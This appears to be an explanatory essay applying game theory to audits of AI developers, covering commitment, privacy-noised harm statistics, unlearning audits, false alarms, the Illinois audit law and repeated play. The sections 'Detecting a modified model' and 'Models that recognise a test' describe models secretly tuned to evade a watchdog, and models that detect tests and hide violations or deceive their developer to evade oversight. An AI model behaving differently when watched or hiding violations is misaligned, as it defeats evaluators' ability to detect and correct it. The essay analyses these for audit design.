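A related result comes from contests in which two players divide their resources among several battlefields. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. This can happen only if the ratio between the two players' valuations of a battlefield takes at most two different values across all battlefields. The equilibria coincide if the ratio is the same everywhere, because rescaling one player's payoffs then makes the contest constant-sum. When the valuations differ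 more, a leader with enough resources commits more of them to the battlefield it values most and fewer to the others, and both players gain in the paper's two-battlefield example.

### A worked example

Suppose the audit intensity x is also the probability of catching a violation. A violation of size y gives the developer y − xy − y²/2, where y is the developer's gain, xy is the expected penalty, and y²/2 reflects the diminishing value of larger violations. The auditor gets −y + xy − x², where y is the harm, xy is the part of the harm it expects to undo, and x² is the cost of auditing.

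The developer's best response is y = 1 − x. The auditor's best intensity for a given y is x = y/2. The Nash equilibrium is x = 1/3 and y = 2/3, where both conditions hold, and the auditor's payoff there is −2/3 + 2/9 − 1/9 = −5/9.

The test shows that the auditor can do better by committing. At the Nash equilibrium, an increase in y lowers the auditor's payoff at a rate of 1 − x = 2/3, and each unit of x lowers y by one unit. A small increase in auditing therefore brings a benefit of 2/3 per unit by reducing y, which an auditor who has not committed ignores. Substituting y = 1 − x into the auditor's payoff gives −1 + 2x − 2x², which is highest at x = 1/2.

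| | Nash | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Audit intensity | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Size of the violation | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Auditor's payoff | −5/9 | −1/2 |
| Developer's payoff | 2/9 | 1/8 |

So the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria differ in policy, payoff and conduct. Commitment also makes the developer worse off, whereas it didn't change the developer's payoff in the single costly audit. The auditor's commitment still has to be binding, because if the developer chose y = 1/2 and the auditor could reconsider, the auditor would cut its intensity to 1/4.

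One advantage for the auditor in this game is that the developer always has a single best response. The auditor therefore doesn't depend on a tie-breaking rule, and small mistakes in its commitment reduce its payoff only slightly. An auditor that commits to 0.45 instead of 0.5 gets −0.505 instead of −0.5. In the single costly audit, an auditor that commits to 0.35 instead of 0.4 gets −7.9 instead of −0.4, because the developer then violates.

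### Harm statistics with privacy noise

Two models of AI auditing from 2026 involve graded choices. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, an auditor examines statistics about the harm an AI system causes, such as how often it wrongly flags people from a particular group. A trusted service adds random noise to each statistic before releasing it. This protection, called differential privacy, limits what anyone can learn about any individual in the data. The privacy budget is limited, so making one statistic more accurate makes the others less accurate.

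The auditor divides the privacy budget and its investigators' follow-up time among the statistics. The developer sees both decisions and then chooses how much effort to put into reducing each harm. A statistic's observability is its share of the follow-up time multiplied by a score between 0 and 1 for how informative it is. The developer minimises the cost of its effort plus the remaining harm, weighting each harm by its observability, so it neglects harms that the auditor can't observe well.

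The auditor aims to minimise what the paper calls the observability gap. This is the sum of the remaining harms, each multiplied by its social importance and by one minus its observability. According to the paper, the gap should not be read as the amount of undetected harm, because observability is a score, not a probability.

The paper's worked example has three harms, each of size 1 before any effort, and the first is three times as important as the others. If the auditor splits the privacy budget of 3 and its follow-up time evenly, the developer puts the same effort into reducing each harm, each falls to 0.838, and the observability gap is 3.31. If the auditor instead gives the first statistic 60 percent of the follow-up time and 80 percent of the privacy budget, the developer reduces the first harm to 0.687 and the other two only to 0.952, and the gap falls by 17 percent, to 2.74.

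The paper searches for better allocations with an algorithm that improves an allocation step by step while recalculating the developer's response. In simulations with a strategic developer and all but the tightest privacy budget, the algorithm reduced the gap by 5 to 14 percent compared with an even split when all harms were equally important. When importance varied, it reduced the gap by 20 to 44 percent compared with an even split and by 13 to 20 percent compared with an allocation proportional to importance. The data were synthetic, and the paper doesn't claim that real developers respond this way.

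*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* doesn't solve the game without commitment, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from its formulas. An auditor that can't commit takes the developer's effort as given. Because follow-up time and accuracy multiply each other, the auditor does best to put all of both into one statistic. In the only Nash equilibrium of the three-harm example, it chooses the statistic for the first harm, which remains the most important even after the developer has reduced it.

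| Allocation in the three-harm example | Observability gap |
|---|---|
| Even split | 3.31 |
| The paper's weighted split | 2.74 |
| Both resources in proportion to importance | 2.73 |
| Everything on the first statistic (Nash) | 2.09 |

Putting everything on the first statistic is also the best fixed allocation the auditor could announce. Commitment can improve on it only if the auditor randomises, giving each of the other two statistics about a 3 percent chance of receiving everything. Even then, the gap falls only from 2.09 to 2.08. The example shows how the developer responds, but the auditor hardly needs to anticipate that response to choose well. The paper treats its algorithm's advantage over proportional allocation as the value of anticipating the developer. Some of that advantage may come from concentrating resources, since the auditor in the example beats proportional allocation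 by about 23 percent even without commitment.

Committing to a fixed allocation can even make the outcome worse. Suppose there are two equally important harms and a privacy budget of 2, with the other formulas unchanged. The best fixed allocation is an even split, with a gap of about 1.07. In the Nash equilibrium, the auditor in effect tosses a coin and puts the whole budget on one statistic. The developer doesn't know which, so it works equally on both, and the gap is about 0.83. An auditor that publicly committed to the coin toss but hid the result would do just as well. The model excludes this option because its auditor always announces the actual allocation.

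### Audits of machine unlearning

*Governing AI Forgetting* instead assumes that a developer asked to remove people's data from a trained model doesn't know how intensively the auditor will inspect. The paper justifies this simultaneous play by citing unannounced inspections by European data protection authorities.

The developer chooses a certification level ε, which limits how far the model may differ statistically from one trained without the deleted data. A smaller ε means more thorough removal but a less accurate model. The accuracy loss is proportional to 1/ε and to the square of the share of data the developer must delete. The auditor chooses a number of inspections m, each costing c. It catches the developer with probability 1 − e^(−mε), so weak unlearning is easier to detect. A developer that fails any inspection pays a fine F and must bring the model to a minimum standard.

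The auditor's payoff is a weighted sum of its net income (fines minus the cost of inspections) and a penalty proportional to ε that represents its concern for privacy. In simultaneous play, the auditor can't influence ε, so it chooses m only to maximise its net income, and its concern for privacy doesn't affect how often it inspects.

The paper proves that the game has a single Nash equilibrium, in which the auditor carries out m = ln(Fε/c)/ε inspections. As people ask the developer to delete more data, the developer unlearns less thoroughly. The auditor inspects more at first, but if the fine is high, it eventually inspects less because violations have become easier to find. The paper calls this the unlearning audit paradox. Higher fines lead to more thorough unlearning, with diminishing returns. A fine can therefore change the developer's conduct even without commitment by the auditor,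 unlike in Tsebelis's two-by-two game.

*Governing AI Forgetting* also solves a version in which the auditor announces m first. It uses a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every player's plan remains a best response at each later stage. Conitzer explains that a Stackelberg strategy can be seen as this kind of equilibrium in a larger game that begins with the commitment. The paper's own results therefore compare the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria.

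Disclosure raises the auditor's total payoff, but its effect on privacy depends on the auditor's priorities. If the auditor gives enough weight to money, it commits to fewer inspections and the developer unlearns less thoroughly. In the paper's simulations, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563 percent and the developer's by up to 41 percent. The paper calls this a win-win solution, but the people who asked for the deletion do not benefit. The very large percentages should be read with caution, because they can arise when the payoff without disclosure is close to zero.

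The next table shows solutions to the paper's simplified equations for a fine of 20, an inspection cost of 1 and a request to delete 2 percent of the data. The other settings come from the paper's simulations, which used a small model that recognises handwritten digits.

| | Undisclosed (Nash) | Disclosed (commitment) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Certification level ε | 0.084 | 0.119 |
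| Probability of a fine | 40% | 27% |
| Auditor's payoff | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Developer's payoff | −17.0 | −12.5 |

The minimum standard in these simulations is ε = 0.1. Without disclosure, the developer unlearns more thoroughly than the standard requires, and with disclosure it fails to meet the standard. The paper attributes the auditor's gain to lower costs and higher income from fines. But in its formulas, fewer inspections always mean a lower probability of a fine, so the gain in net income can come only from lower costs. Here the auditor's expected income from fines falls from 8.1 to 5.4, while its inspection costs fall from 6.2 to 2.7.

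The test for graded choices explains why the auditor commits to fewer inspections than in the Nash equilibrium. At that equilibrium, slightly weaker unlearning raises the auditor's income from fines at a rate of cm/ε, here about 74 per unit of ε. The simulations give money and privacy equal weights of 0.5, so a whole unit of ε counts as no worse than losing one unit of money. Since ε is only about 0.1, privacy hardly affects the result. An auditor that counted a unit of ε as worse than losing about 74 units of money would commit to more inspections than in the Nash equilibrium, and the developer would be worse off. If the auditor counted the two as equally bad, this reasoning implies that the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria would coincide, so the paper's claim that disclosure always raises the auditor's payoff must have an exception there.

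In both versions of the model, even a developer that exactly meets the minimum standard can fail an inspection. With 6.2 inspections, it would pay the fine 46 percent of the time. Extra inspections therefore lead to more fines for developers that meet the standard as well as those that don't. An audit that allowed for some statistical error could give quite different results.

The unlearning audit paradox may depend on secrecy, because *Governing AI Forgetting* establishes it only for undisclosed audits. Solving the undisclosed and disclosed versions for larger requests, with a fine of 20 and equal weights, gives the following numbers of inspections.

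| Share of data to delete | Undisclosed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 25% | 7.1 | 5.0 |

The number of inspections peaks and then falls slightly without disclosure, but keeps rising with disclosure. At a fine of 30, it also declines very slightly with disclosure, so the paradox doesn't strictly require secrecy. The effect is weak in both versions at these settings.

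As real-world support, the paper cites China, which has high fines and which it expects to have many deletion requests. China's 2025 rules call for less frequent audits of how companies handle personal information. The comparison is loose because the paper doesn't measure the number of requests, and a government may have many reasons to audit less. The example is also closer to the version of the model with disclosed auditing, where the predicted decline nearly vanishes, because developers can know from a published rule how often to expect audits.

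## AI audits in practice: what the developer can see and what an audit can find

A developer that knows the audit rate still doesn't know when the auditor will come or what the audit will find. Most of the games so far assumed that the developer knew either the audit odds or nothing, and that an audit always revealed any violation. Often neither assumption holds for audits of AI developers, and relaxing them changes how much the auditor gains from commitment and when the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria coincide.

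### What the developer knows when it acts

In the running example, an audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 1, a missed violation lowers it by 10, and a caught violation lowers it by 3. The developer gains 2 if its violation goes undetected and loses 3 if it is caught. The next table adds a developer that learns whether there will be an audit before it decides what to do.

| What the developer learns before acting | Audit probability | Violation probability | Auditor's payoff |
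|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Nash) | 0.4 | 1/7 | −1.43 |
| The odds (commitment) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Whether there is an audit | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A developer that can see an audit coming complies when there is one and violates when there isn't. The auditor then loses 1 if it audits and 10 if it doesn't, so it audits every time. It doesn't need to commit to this policy in advance, because the developer would notice a skipped audit and violate. An auditor that can't commit to an audit probability therefore does better when the developer can see audits coming, while an auditor that can commit does worse.

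A leaked audit list does far more harm when the auditor can't audit every time. Suppose the auditor has enough staff to audit 40 percent of the time. If it keeps the list secret, it deters every violation and its payoff is −0.4. If the list leaks, the developer violates whenever no audit is scheduled, and the auditor's payoff falls to −6.4.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study institutions such as lenders that check applicants' claims. They assume that applicants know the probability of being checked. They have in mind policies that an institution publishes or a law fixes, such as statutory credential checks, and contrast these with an ordinary inspection game, where the inspection probability is unknown.

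Many audits fall between the Stackelberg and simultaneous-move cases. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) analyzes games in which the other side can observe some of the leader's actions but not all. For example, an AI developer would notice examiners arriving at its offices but wouldn't know which training runs they planned to examine. The visits are then a commitment, while the choice of what to examine is still a simultaneous move.

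### Seeing the commitment through noise

Economists have disagreed about how clearly the follower must see the leader's commitment for the leader to benefit from it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the follower observes the leader's choice with even a slight error. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, explain this result with a similar game in which two firms each choose between two output levels, S and C. The leader's payoff is listed first.

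| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader gets 1.60 more from C than from S whatever the follower does. If both firms choose at the same time, the leader plays C, the follower does best by matching it, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower sees the leader's choice first, the leader plays S, the follower matches S, and the leader gets 4.80.

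Suppose the follower receives a signal of the leader's choice that is wrong 1 percent of the time. A follower that is certain the leader has played S will treat a signal of C as an error, so it plays S whatever the signal. The leader can then switch to C without changing the follower's response, and get 6.40. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the leader plays C and the follower ignores the signal, as if it had seen nothing. This holds however small the error rate is.

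Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. If the players can randomise, the game also has an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. With an error rate of 1 percent, the leader plays S 99 percent of the time. The signal matters again because the follower is now unsure what the leader played. A signal of C is as likely to be an error as a true report, so the follower is indifferent after seeing it and plays S with probability 0.49. After a signal of S, the follower always plays S. The leader gets 4.78, close to the full 4.80, and still gets 4.60 with an error rate of 10 percent.

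Both kinds of equilibrium exist, so the dispute is about which one people would play. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one near the Stackelberg outcome. In Huck and Müller's laboratory test, 19 of 20 leaders chose S by the fifth round when the signal was wrong 1 percent of the time. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the reply to games with more than two players, such as an auditor and several developers. In games without accidental ties, at least one equilibrium outcome of the noise-free game is always close to an equilibrium outcome with small noise.

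The running example has no stable pair of pure strategies even without a signal, so Bagwell's pure equilibrium doesn't arise. Suppose the developer gets a signal of whether there is an audit, and the signal is wrong with probability ε. In equilibrium, the developer complies after a signal of an audit and violates with probability 1/(10 − 13ε) after a signal of no audit. The auditor's payoff is

−1 − 3ε/(10 − 13ε).

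The payoff is −1.003 when the signal is wrong 1 percent of the time and −1.03 when it is wrong 10 percent of the time. When ε is one half, the signal is worthless and the payoff falls to the Nash payoff of −1.43. Noise therefore gradually reduces the benefit of being seen.

A published audit rate can also lose its value as a commitment if developers have to pay to verify it. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard games a small cost of observing the leader's action returns payoffs to what they would be without observation. A developer confident that the auditor keeps to 0.4 wouldn't pay to check, and an auditor that knew nobody was checking would cut the rate. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational, so the problem may be smaller in practice. An auditor can avoid the problem by making the rate free to verify, for instance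 by publishing its random draws after the audits.

### Not knowing whether the developer knows

An auditor may not know whether the developer can see the auditor's odds. Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model of this situation as a starting point for further research. The auditor first commits to odds. The developer sees them with probability s and otherwise acts without seeing them. The auditor never learns whether the developer saw them.

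The model gives the Stackelberg equilibrium when s is 1 and the Nash equilibrium when s is 0. For values in between, the auditor's policy may match neither. But if the auditor's best commitment is also a Nash policy, as at the Los Angeles checkpoints, it is an equilibrium policy for every value of s (Proposition 6.3).

In the running example, the auditor can therefore audit with probability 0.4 without estimating s. In the equilibrium that Korzhyk and colleagues construct, the developer complies if it sees the audit probability and violates with probability 1/7 if it doesn't. When s is 0.5, the auditor's expected payoff is about −0.91.

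The same game has equilibria that are better for the auditor. At an audit rate of 0.4, a developer that can't see the rate is indifferent between complying and violating, so always complying is also a best response. If the developer always complies, an auditor that secretly stopped auditing would save 0.4 on average, but a developer that saw the change would violate, and the auditor would lose 10. If the developer sees the true rate with probability s, stopping gives the auditor −10s on average, compared with −0.4 for continuing to audit. Stopping is no better than continuing if s is at least 0.04, so a 4 percent chance of discovery is enough to support full compliance.

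The players may not reach this equilibrium. With s at 0.5, the game has equilibria with an audit rate of 0.4 in which the auditor's payoff is anything from −1.43 to −0.4, so the model determines what the auditor should do but not the payoff it will get.

When violations come in degrees, the auditor does have to estimate s, the probability that the developer sees the audit intensity. In the earlier worked example, the auditor's equilibrium intensity is (1 + s)/(3 + s). This rises steadily from 1/3 at s = 0 (no commitment) to 1/2 at s = 1 (full commitment), and equals 3/7 at s = 0.5.

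### Audits that miss violations

Let the detection probability d be the chance that an audit of a violating developer reveals the violation. If the audit misses it, the auditor pays for the audit and suffers the full harm, for a payoff of −11, and the developer gains 2.

At an audit rate of p, the developer gets 2 − 5dp on average from violating, so the deterrence threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.4/d. Auditing a violator saves the auditor 7d on average before the cost of the audit, so the Nash violation rate rises from 1/7 to 1/(7d). The auditor gets −0.4/d with commitment and −10/(7d) without it. These formulas hold when d is above 0.4.

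| Detection probability | Audit probability | Violation probability, Nash | Auditor's payoff, Nash | Auditor's payoff, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.14 | −1.43 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.18 | −1.79 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.29 | −2.86 | −0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | −8.9 | −8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −10 | −10 |

Halving the detection probability d from 1 to 0.5 doubles the audit rate, the Nash violation rate and the commitment gain. Weaker audits thus make commitment more valuable, until d falls below 0.4 and even constant auditing doesn't deter the developer. If d is between 1/7 and 0.4, an audit still saves more than it costs, so the auditor always audits and the developer always violates. If d is below 1/7, the auditor never audits. In both ranges the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria are identical, because no commitment can change what the developer does.

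A committed auditor's payoff drops abruptly from about −1 to about −8.2 as d falls below 0.4. An auditor that overrates its own tests can suffer a similar drop at higher values of d. For example, an auditor that believes d is 0.5 commits to a rate of 0.8 and expects −0.8, but if d is really 0.45, the developer violates and the auditor gets about −8.3. An auditor unsure of its tests should therefore audit more often than the formula gives.

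A heavier penalty can make up for weak detection. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, people respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by the difference in payoff between getting away with a false claim and getting caught. In one example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2, and getting caught lowers the payoff by 2. With a 5 percent chance of detection, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40 percent chance, it is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, so the applicant earns the credential.

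The difference in the running example is 5, from a gain of 2 to a loss of 3. If the loss rises to 8, the difference is 10, and an auditor that audits every time can deter violations with a detection probability of only 0.2. But limited liability and statutory maximum fines restrict how far penalties can rise.

### False alarms

An audit can also accuse a compliant developer. In Avenhaus and Okada's model of announced inspections, a more sensitive test catches more violations but raises more false alarms. Let α be the probability of a false alarm, and let β(α) be the lowest probability of missing a violation that a test can achieve at that α, if the developer hides the violation as well as it can. The developer loses b if caught, gains g if the test misses its violation, and loses f from a false alarm. Avenhaus and Okada show that the auditor chooses the α that solves

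−b(1 − β(α)) + gβ(α) = −fα.

The left side is the developer's expected payoff from violating, and the right side is its expected payoff from complying. In this equilibrium, the auditor makes the test just sensitive enough to deter violations, so the developer complies and every alarm the auditor raises is false.

Suppose the auditor in the running example audits every time, auditing doesn't reduce its payoff, and a false alarm reduces each side's payoff by 1. Suppose also that a test with false-alarm rate α catches a violation with probability √α. If false alarms didn't hurt the developer, the auditor would need to catch 40 percent of violations, with a false-alarm rate of 16 percent. But false alarms make compliance less attractive to the developer, so the auditor has to catch 44 percent of violations, which raises the false-alarm rate to 19 percent and harms more compliant developers.

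In the original game, the cost of an audit made the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria differ. False alarms can do the same even when audits are free. If the developer is certain to comply, the auditor knows that any alarm is false and would rather ignore it. An auditor that hasn't committed to its test therefore acts on alarms only if the developer sometimes violates. In this example, the uncommitted auditor uses the same test as before, but the developer violates about 11 percent of the time, and the auditor's payoff falls from −0.19 to −0.94.

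If the payoffs don't depend on when an alarm is raised, the auditor can wait to decide until the last stage, when it has the most data. Avenhaus and Okada also consider an endless series of checks in which the auditor prefers early detection and early false alarms do more damage. Under further assumptions, the auditor can judge a test by how long it takes on average to raise an alarm against a compliant developer and against a violating one.

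Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that total welfare rises with audit intensity until audits are just intense enough to deter cheating, and then falls because further audits only add false accusations. They also find that a firm prefers severe penalties and little detection if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, while a social planner prefers mild penalties and more detection. An auditor that ignored the harm of wrongly accusing AI developers would have the same bias as the firm.

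### Detecting a modified model

An AI audit's chance of finding a violation depends partly on how well the developer can hide it. In *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a company that hosts an openly available language model and charges by the length of its answers. The company could secretly train the model to give longer answers than the advertised version. A watchdog can't easily inspect the model, but it can collect answers and test whether they come from the advertised version.

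The watchdog collects one answer at a time and stops the deployment once the evidence is strong enough. It must keep its false-alarm probability below a fixed limit α, however long it watches. On average, the best test needs about log(1/α)/KL answers, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

The company's total profit before the watchdog catches it is its profit per answer multiplied by the number of answers it gives. To maximise this total, it maximises profit per unit of KL divergence. Harris and colleagues prove that this choice and a watchdog that tests for exactly the resulting model form a Nash equilibrium when the false-alarm limit is very small. Companies already train models with an objective of this form, which rewards the desired behaviour and penalises divergence from the original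 model, and the game determines how heavy that penalty should be.

The formulas imply that the company would gain nothing by announcing its modified model first. It already chooses the model assuming that the watchdog will run the best possible test against it, so the company's Nash and Stackelberg payoffs are the same.

In the experiments, the auditor knew the original model and the developer's motive but not the modified model, so it trained its own modified version to test against. With Qwen3-8B, this test detected the modification after 1.08 answers on average. With the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it took between 4.4 and 6.6 answers, depending on how the reward was set. A test using the developer's actual modified model took 1.8 to 2.5 answers. A test covering a range of possible modifications took 6.2 to 20.4 answers and raised false alarms in 9 to 20 percent of trials, well above the 5 percent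 limit.

Training the model with the watchdog in mind thus did little to hide the change. But each trial used a single prompt, "Once upon a time", and the modified model routinely gave longer answers to it. A violation that appears only rarely is much harder to find. Suppose a model behaves differently on one prompt in 10,000, and its answer to that prompt contributes a KL divergence of 3. The average divergence is then 0.0003, and by the formula, an auditor with a false-alarm limit of 5 percent needs about 10,000 answers to detect the violation. An auditor with a budget of a few hundred answers would probably miss it.

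### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It then has this information before it acts, even if its developer does not. Keeping the audit list secret from the developer does not prevent this if the model can identify the audit from the test prompts.

Suppose a test would find a violation with probability 0.9 if the model didn't recognise the test, but the model recognises it with probability r and then hides the violation. The detection probability is then 0.9(1 − r). In the running example, deterrence requires a detection probability of at least 0.4, so no audit rate deters violations once r exceeds 5/9, or about 56 percent. At r = 1/3, the auditor can still deter violations, but it has to audit two-thirds of the time.

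Adding test prompts helps only if the model's chance of recognising each one is independent of the others. If it recognises each of 20 prompts with probability 0.9, it misses at least one 88 percent of the time. If all 20 share a feature that identifies them as tests, they are no more useful than one. The auditor also benefits when the model mistakes ordinary users for testers, because it then behaves well with them too. The auditor can therefore gain by making either tests or ordinary use look more like the other.

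Deterrence works only on a developer that knows about the violation. If a model hides its behaviour from the developer as well as the auditor, the developer may believe that it complies, and a heavier fine won't directly change the model's conduct. A new Illinois law addresses part of this problem, but only for deception that the developer discovers. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, developers will have to report cases outside controlled tests in which a model deceives its developer to evade oversight, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm.

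### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first law in the United States to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must hire the auditors themselves, starting in 2028. The requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditors check whether they follow it.

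In terms of the running example, the law publicly sets the audit probability at 1. The auditor can't skip a year, and the certainty of an audit deters violations if audits are good enough. But the auditor may still be able to choose how carefully to look. Suppose a thorough examination costs the auditor 1, and a cursory one costs nothing and finds nothing. Choosing between them is the same as choosing between "audit" and "no audit" in the original game. If nothing binds the auditor to be thorough, it is thorough 40 percent of the time and the developer violates one time in seven, even though an audit takes place every year.

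The auditor's dependence on the developer's fee could make this worse. In the running example, catching a violation saves the auditor 7 before the cost of the audit. If the fear of losing a client cuts that saving to 2, the Nash violation rate rises from 1/7 to 1/2. If the saving falls below 1, the auditor never looks carefully and the developer always violates. A reputation for rigour, or liability for careless work, would have the opposite effect.

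Disclosure may help with this. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the public will see redacted summaries of the audits, while the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will receive the full reports. The state could also re-examine audits at random, at a published rate. That would create a second audit game, with the auditor in the developer's place, and would come closer to binding the auditor to a standard of care.

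The penalty is less certain than the audit. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation. Suppose a developer caught by the annual audit loses whatever it gained from a violation and pays the full $3 million. With a detection probability of 0.5, this deters only violations worth less than $3 million to the developer. Raising the probability to 0.9 raises that threshold to $27 million. Several violations would bring a larger total fine, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine. But $3 million is only 0.6 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to these audits, and the attorney general may seek less.

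TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, CBS News reports. This objection is serious in Avenhaus and Okada's model, where the auditor deters violations by announcing beforehand exactly what will raise an alarm. Without an agreed test, a developer can't work out how likely an auditor is to catch a violation or make a false accusation. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, was satisfied that enough specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, but two capable firms could still judge the same conduct differently.

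Developers also have some influence over what counts as a violation, because they write the frameworks that auditors check. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, but a developer that expects strict audits has a reason to make its promises vague. The games considered so far omit this choice because they take the rule as given.

New York's law sets a looser audit schedule. According to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), it requires only one independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. After passing that audit, a developer is in the same position as one whose auditor has no audits left in the multi-period games, so any deterrence has to come from something other than the required audit.

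A public authority that may inspect whenever it likes, but has no duty to inspect at any particular rate, is closer to the auditor in the Nash equilibrium, who has not committed to an inspection rate. A developer might still learn the authority's habits over a long relationship.

Evaluators who work permanently inside a company give up secrecy in return for better access. In the running example, if occasional visitors would find a violation only 30 percent of the time, no schedule of visits deters the developer, and the auditor's best payoff is −8.9. If a resident evaluator costs the same as visiting every time but would find the violation half the time, the developer complies and the auditor's payoff is −1, even though the developer always knows the evaluator is there.

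## Long relationships in which the auditor is not bound

An auditor that can't bind itself may still keep its promises if it expects to face developers again. In a single round of the running example, the developer doesn't believe an unbound auditor's promise to audit 40 percent of the time, so the auditor gets −1.43 instead of −0.4. But if skipping an audit leads to more violations later, the auditor has its own reason to audit. Whether this is enough depends on when the relationship ends and how much of the auditor's past conduct developers can see.

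### A known last round

Suppose the two sides play the running example ten times and both know that the tenth round is the last. The auditor has no fixed budget and can audit in every round. In round ten there are no later rounds to influence, so both sides play the one-round Nash equilibrium whatever happened earlier. Nothing they do in round nine can change this, so they play the one-round equilibrium in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Over the ten rounds the auditor gets about −14.3, compared with −4 under commitment.

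The argument requires the one-round game to have only one Nash equilibrium, as the running example does. If it had two, the developer could promise to play the auditor's preferred equilibrium in round ten if the auditor had kept its word until then. Backward induction also assumes that each side is certain of the other's payoffs. Even slight doubt about them can change the result, as in the reputation models below.

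### A draw that anyone can check

Now suppose there is no known last round. The discount factor δ is the weight a player gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is lower if the player is impatient or the relationship may end.

The auditor announces that a public lottery will decide when it audits. After the developer chooses whether to comply, the lottery draws a digit from 0 to 9, and the auditor is supposed to audit if the digit is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Everyone can see the digit and whether the auditor then audits. The developer complies as long as the auditor has never skipped a required audit. After the first skipped audit, both play the one-round Nash equilibrium forever.

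When the lottery calls for an audit, the auditor can save 1 by skipping it. From the next round on, it would then get −10/7 per round instead of −0.4, a loss of 36/35 each time. It therefore keeps its word if

1 ≤ 36/35 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 36/35 × δ/(1 − δ).

This holds when δ is at least 35/71, or about 0.49. At an audit rate of 0.4, the developer gains nothing by violating, so complying is a best response. The commitment outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, even though the auditor is not bound.

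The required discount factor of 0.49 is low. With one round a year, an agency head who discounts next year's payoffs by 5 percent and has a one-in-three chance of leaving the job each year has a discount factor of about 0.63. The punishment also doesn't have to last forever. Two rounds of Nash play are enough if δ is at least 0.61, and one round if δ is at least 0.97.

Lowering the audit cost below 7 doesn't make the auditor's promise easier to keep. It reduces the saving from a skipped audit and the loss from returning to Nash play by the same proportion, so the required discount factor stays at 0.49. At a cost of 15, the required discount factor is 0.79. A heavier fine makes the promise easier to keep. Raising the developer's loss when caught from 3 to 8 lowers the required discount factor to 0.45, because the auditor then has more to lose from a return to Nash play.

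The arrangement also works for an auditor that faces a new developer every round, because each developer's reason to comply is the audit odds in its own round. Later developers do need to be able to check the record.

However, the threat behind the promise is weak, because the developer gets 0 both from complying with a trustworthy auditor and in the Nash equilibrium, so it loses nothing by forgiving a skipped audit. An auditor that had skipped one could propose a fresh start, and the developer would have no reason to refuse. If the auditor expects to be forgiven, it has no reason to keep its promise.

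### The folk theorem and the problem of selection

Repetition also makes many other outcomes possible. According to the folk theorem, if both players are patient enough and can see what the other has done, almost any average payoffs they can jointly achieve are equilibrium payoffs, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it.

In the running example, the auditor can keep the developer's payoff from exceeding 0 by auditing often. The developer can keep the auditor's payoff from exceeding −4 by always violating, since the auditor's best reply is to audit every time. The auditor's average payoff in a repeated-game equilibrium can therefore be anything between −4 and 0, including some payoffs much worse than in the one-round Nash equilibrium.

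In a long relationship, some equilibria are better for both sides than the outcome when the auditor commits to fixed audit odds. Suppose violations come to light at the end of each round even without an audit. The auditor could then stop auditing, on the understanding that the developer complies in 99 rounds out of 100 and violates in the hundredth. If either side breaks this arrangement, both return to Nash play. The auditor gets about −0.1 per round and the developer about 0.02, compared with −0.4 and 0 under commitment. The developer has to be very patient, with a discount factor of at least 0.993, and the people harmed in the hundredth round might call the arrangement collusion.

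The folk theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will reach. Playing the one-round Nash equilibrium in every round is still an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Announcing a lottery gives the two sides an outcome to coordinate on, but the developer still has to believe the auditor will follow the lottery.

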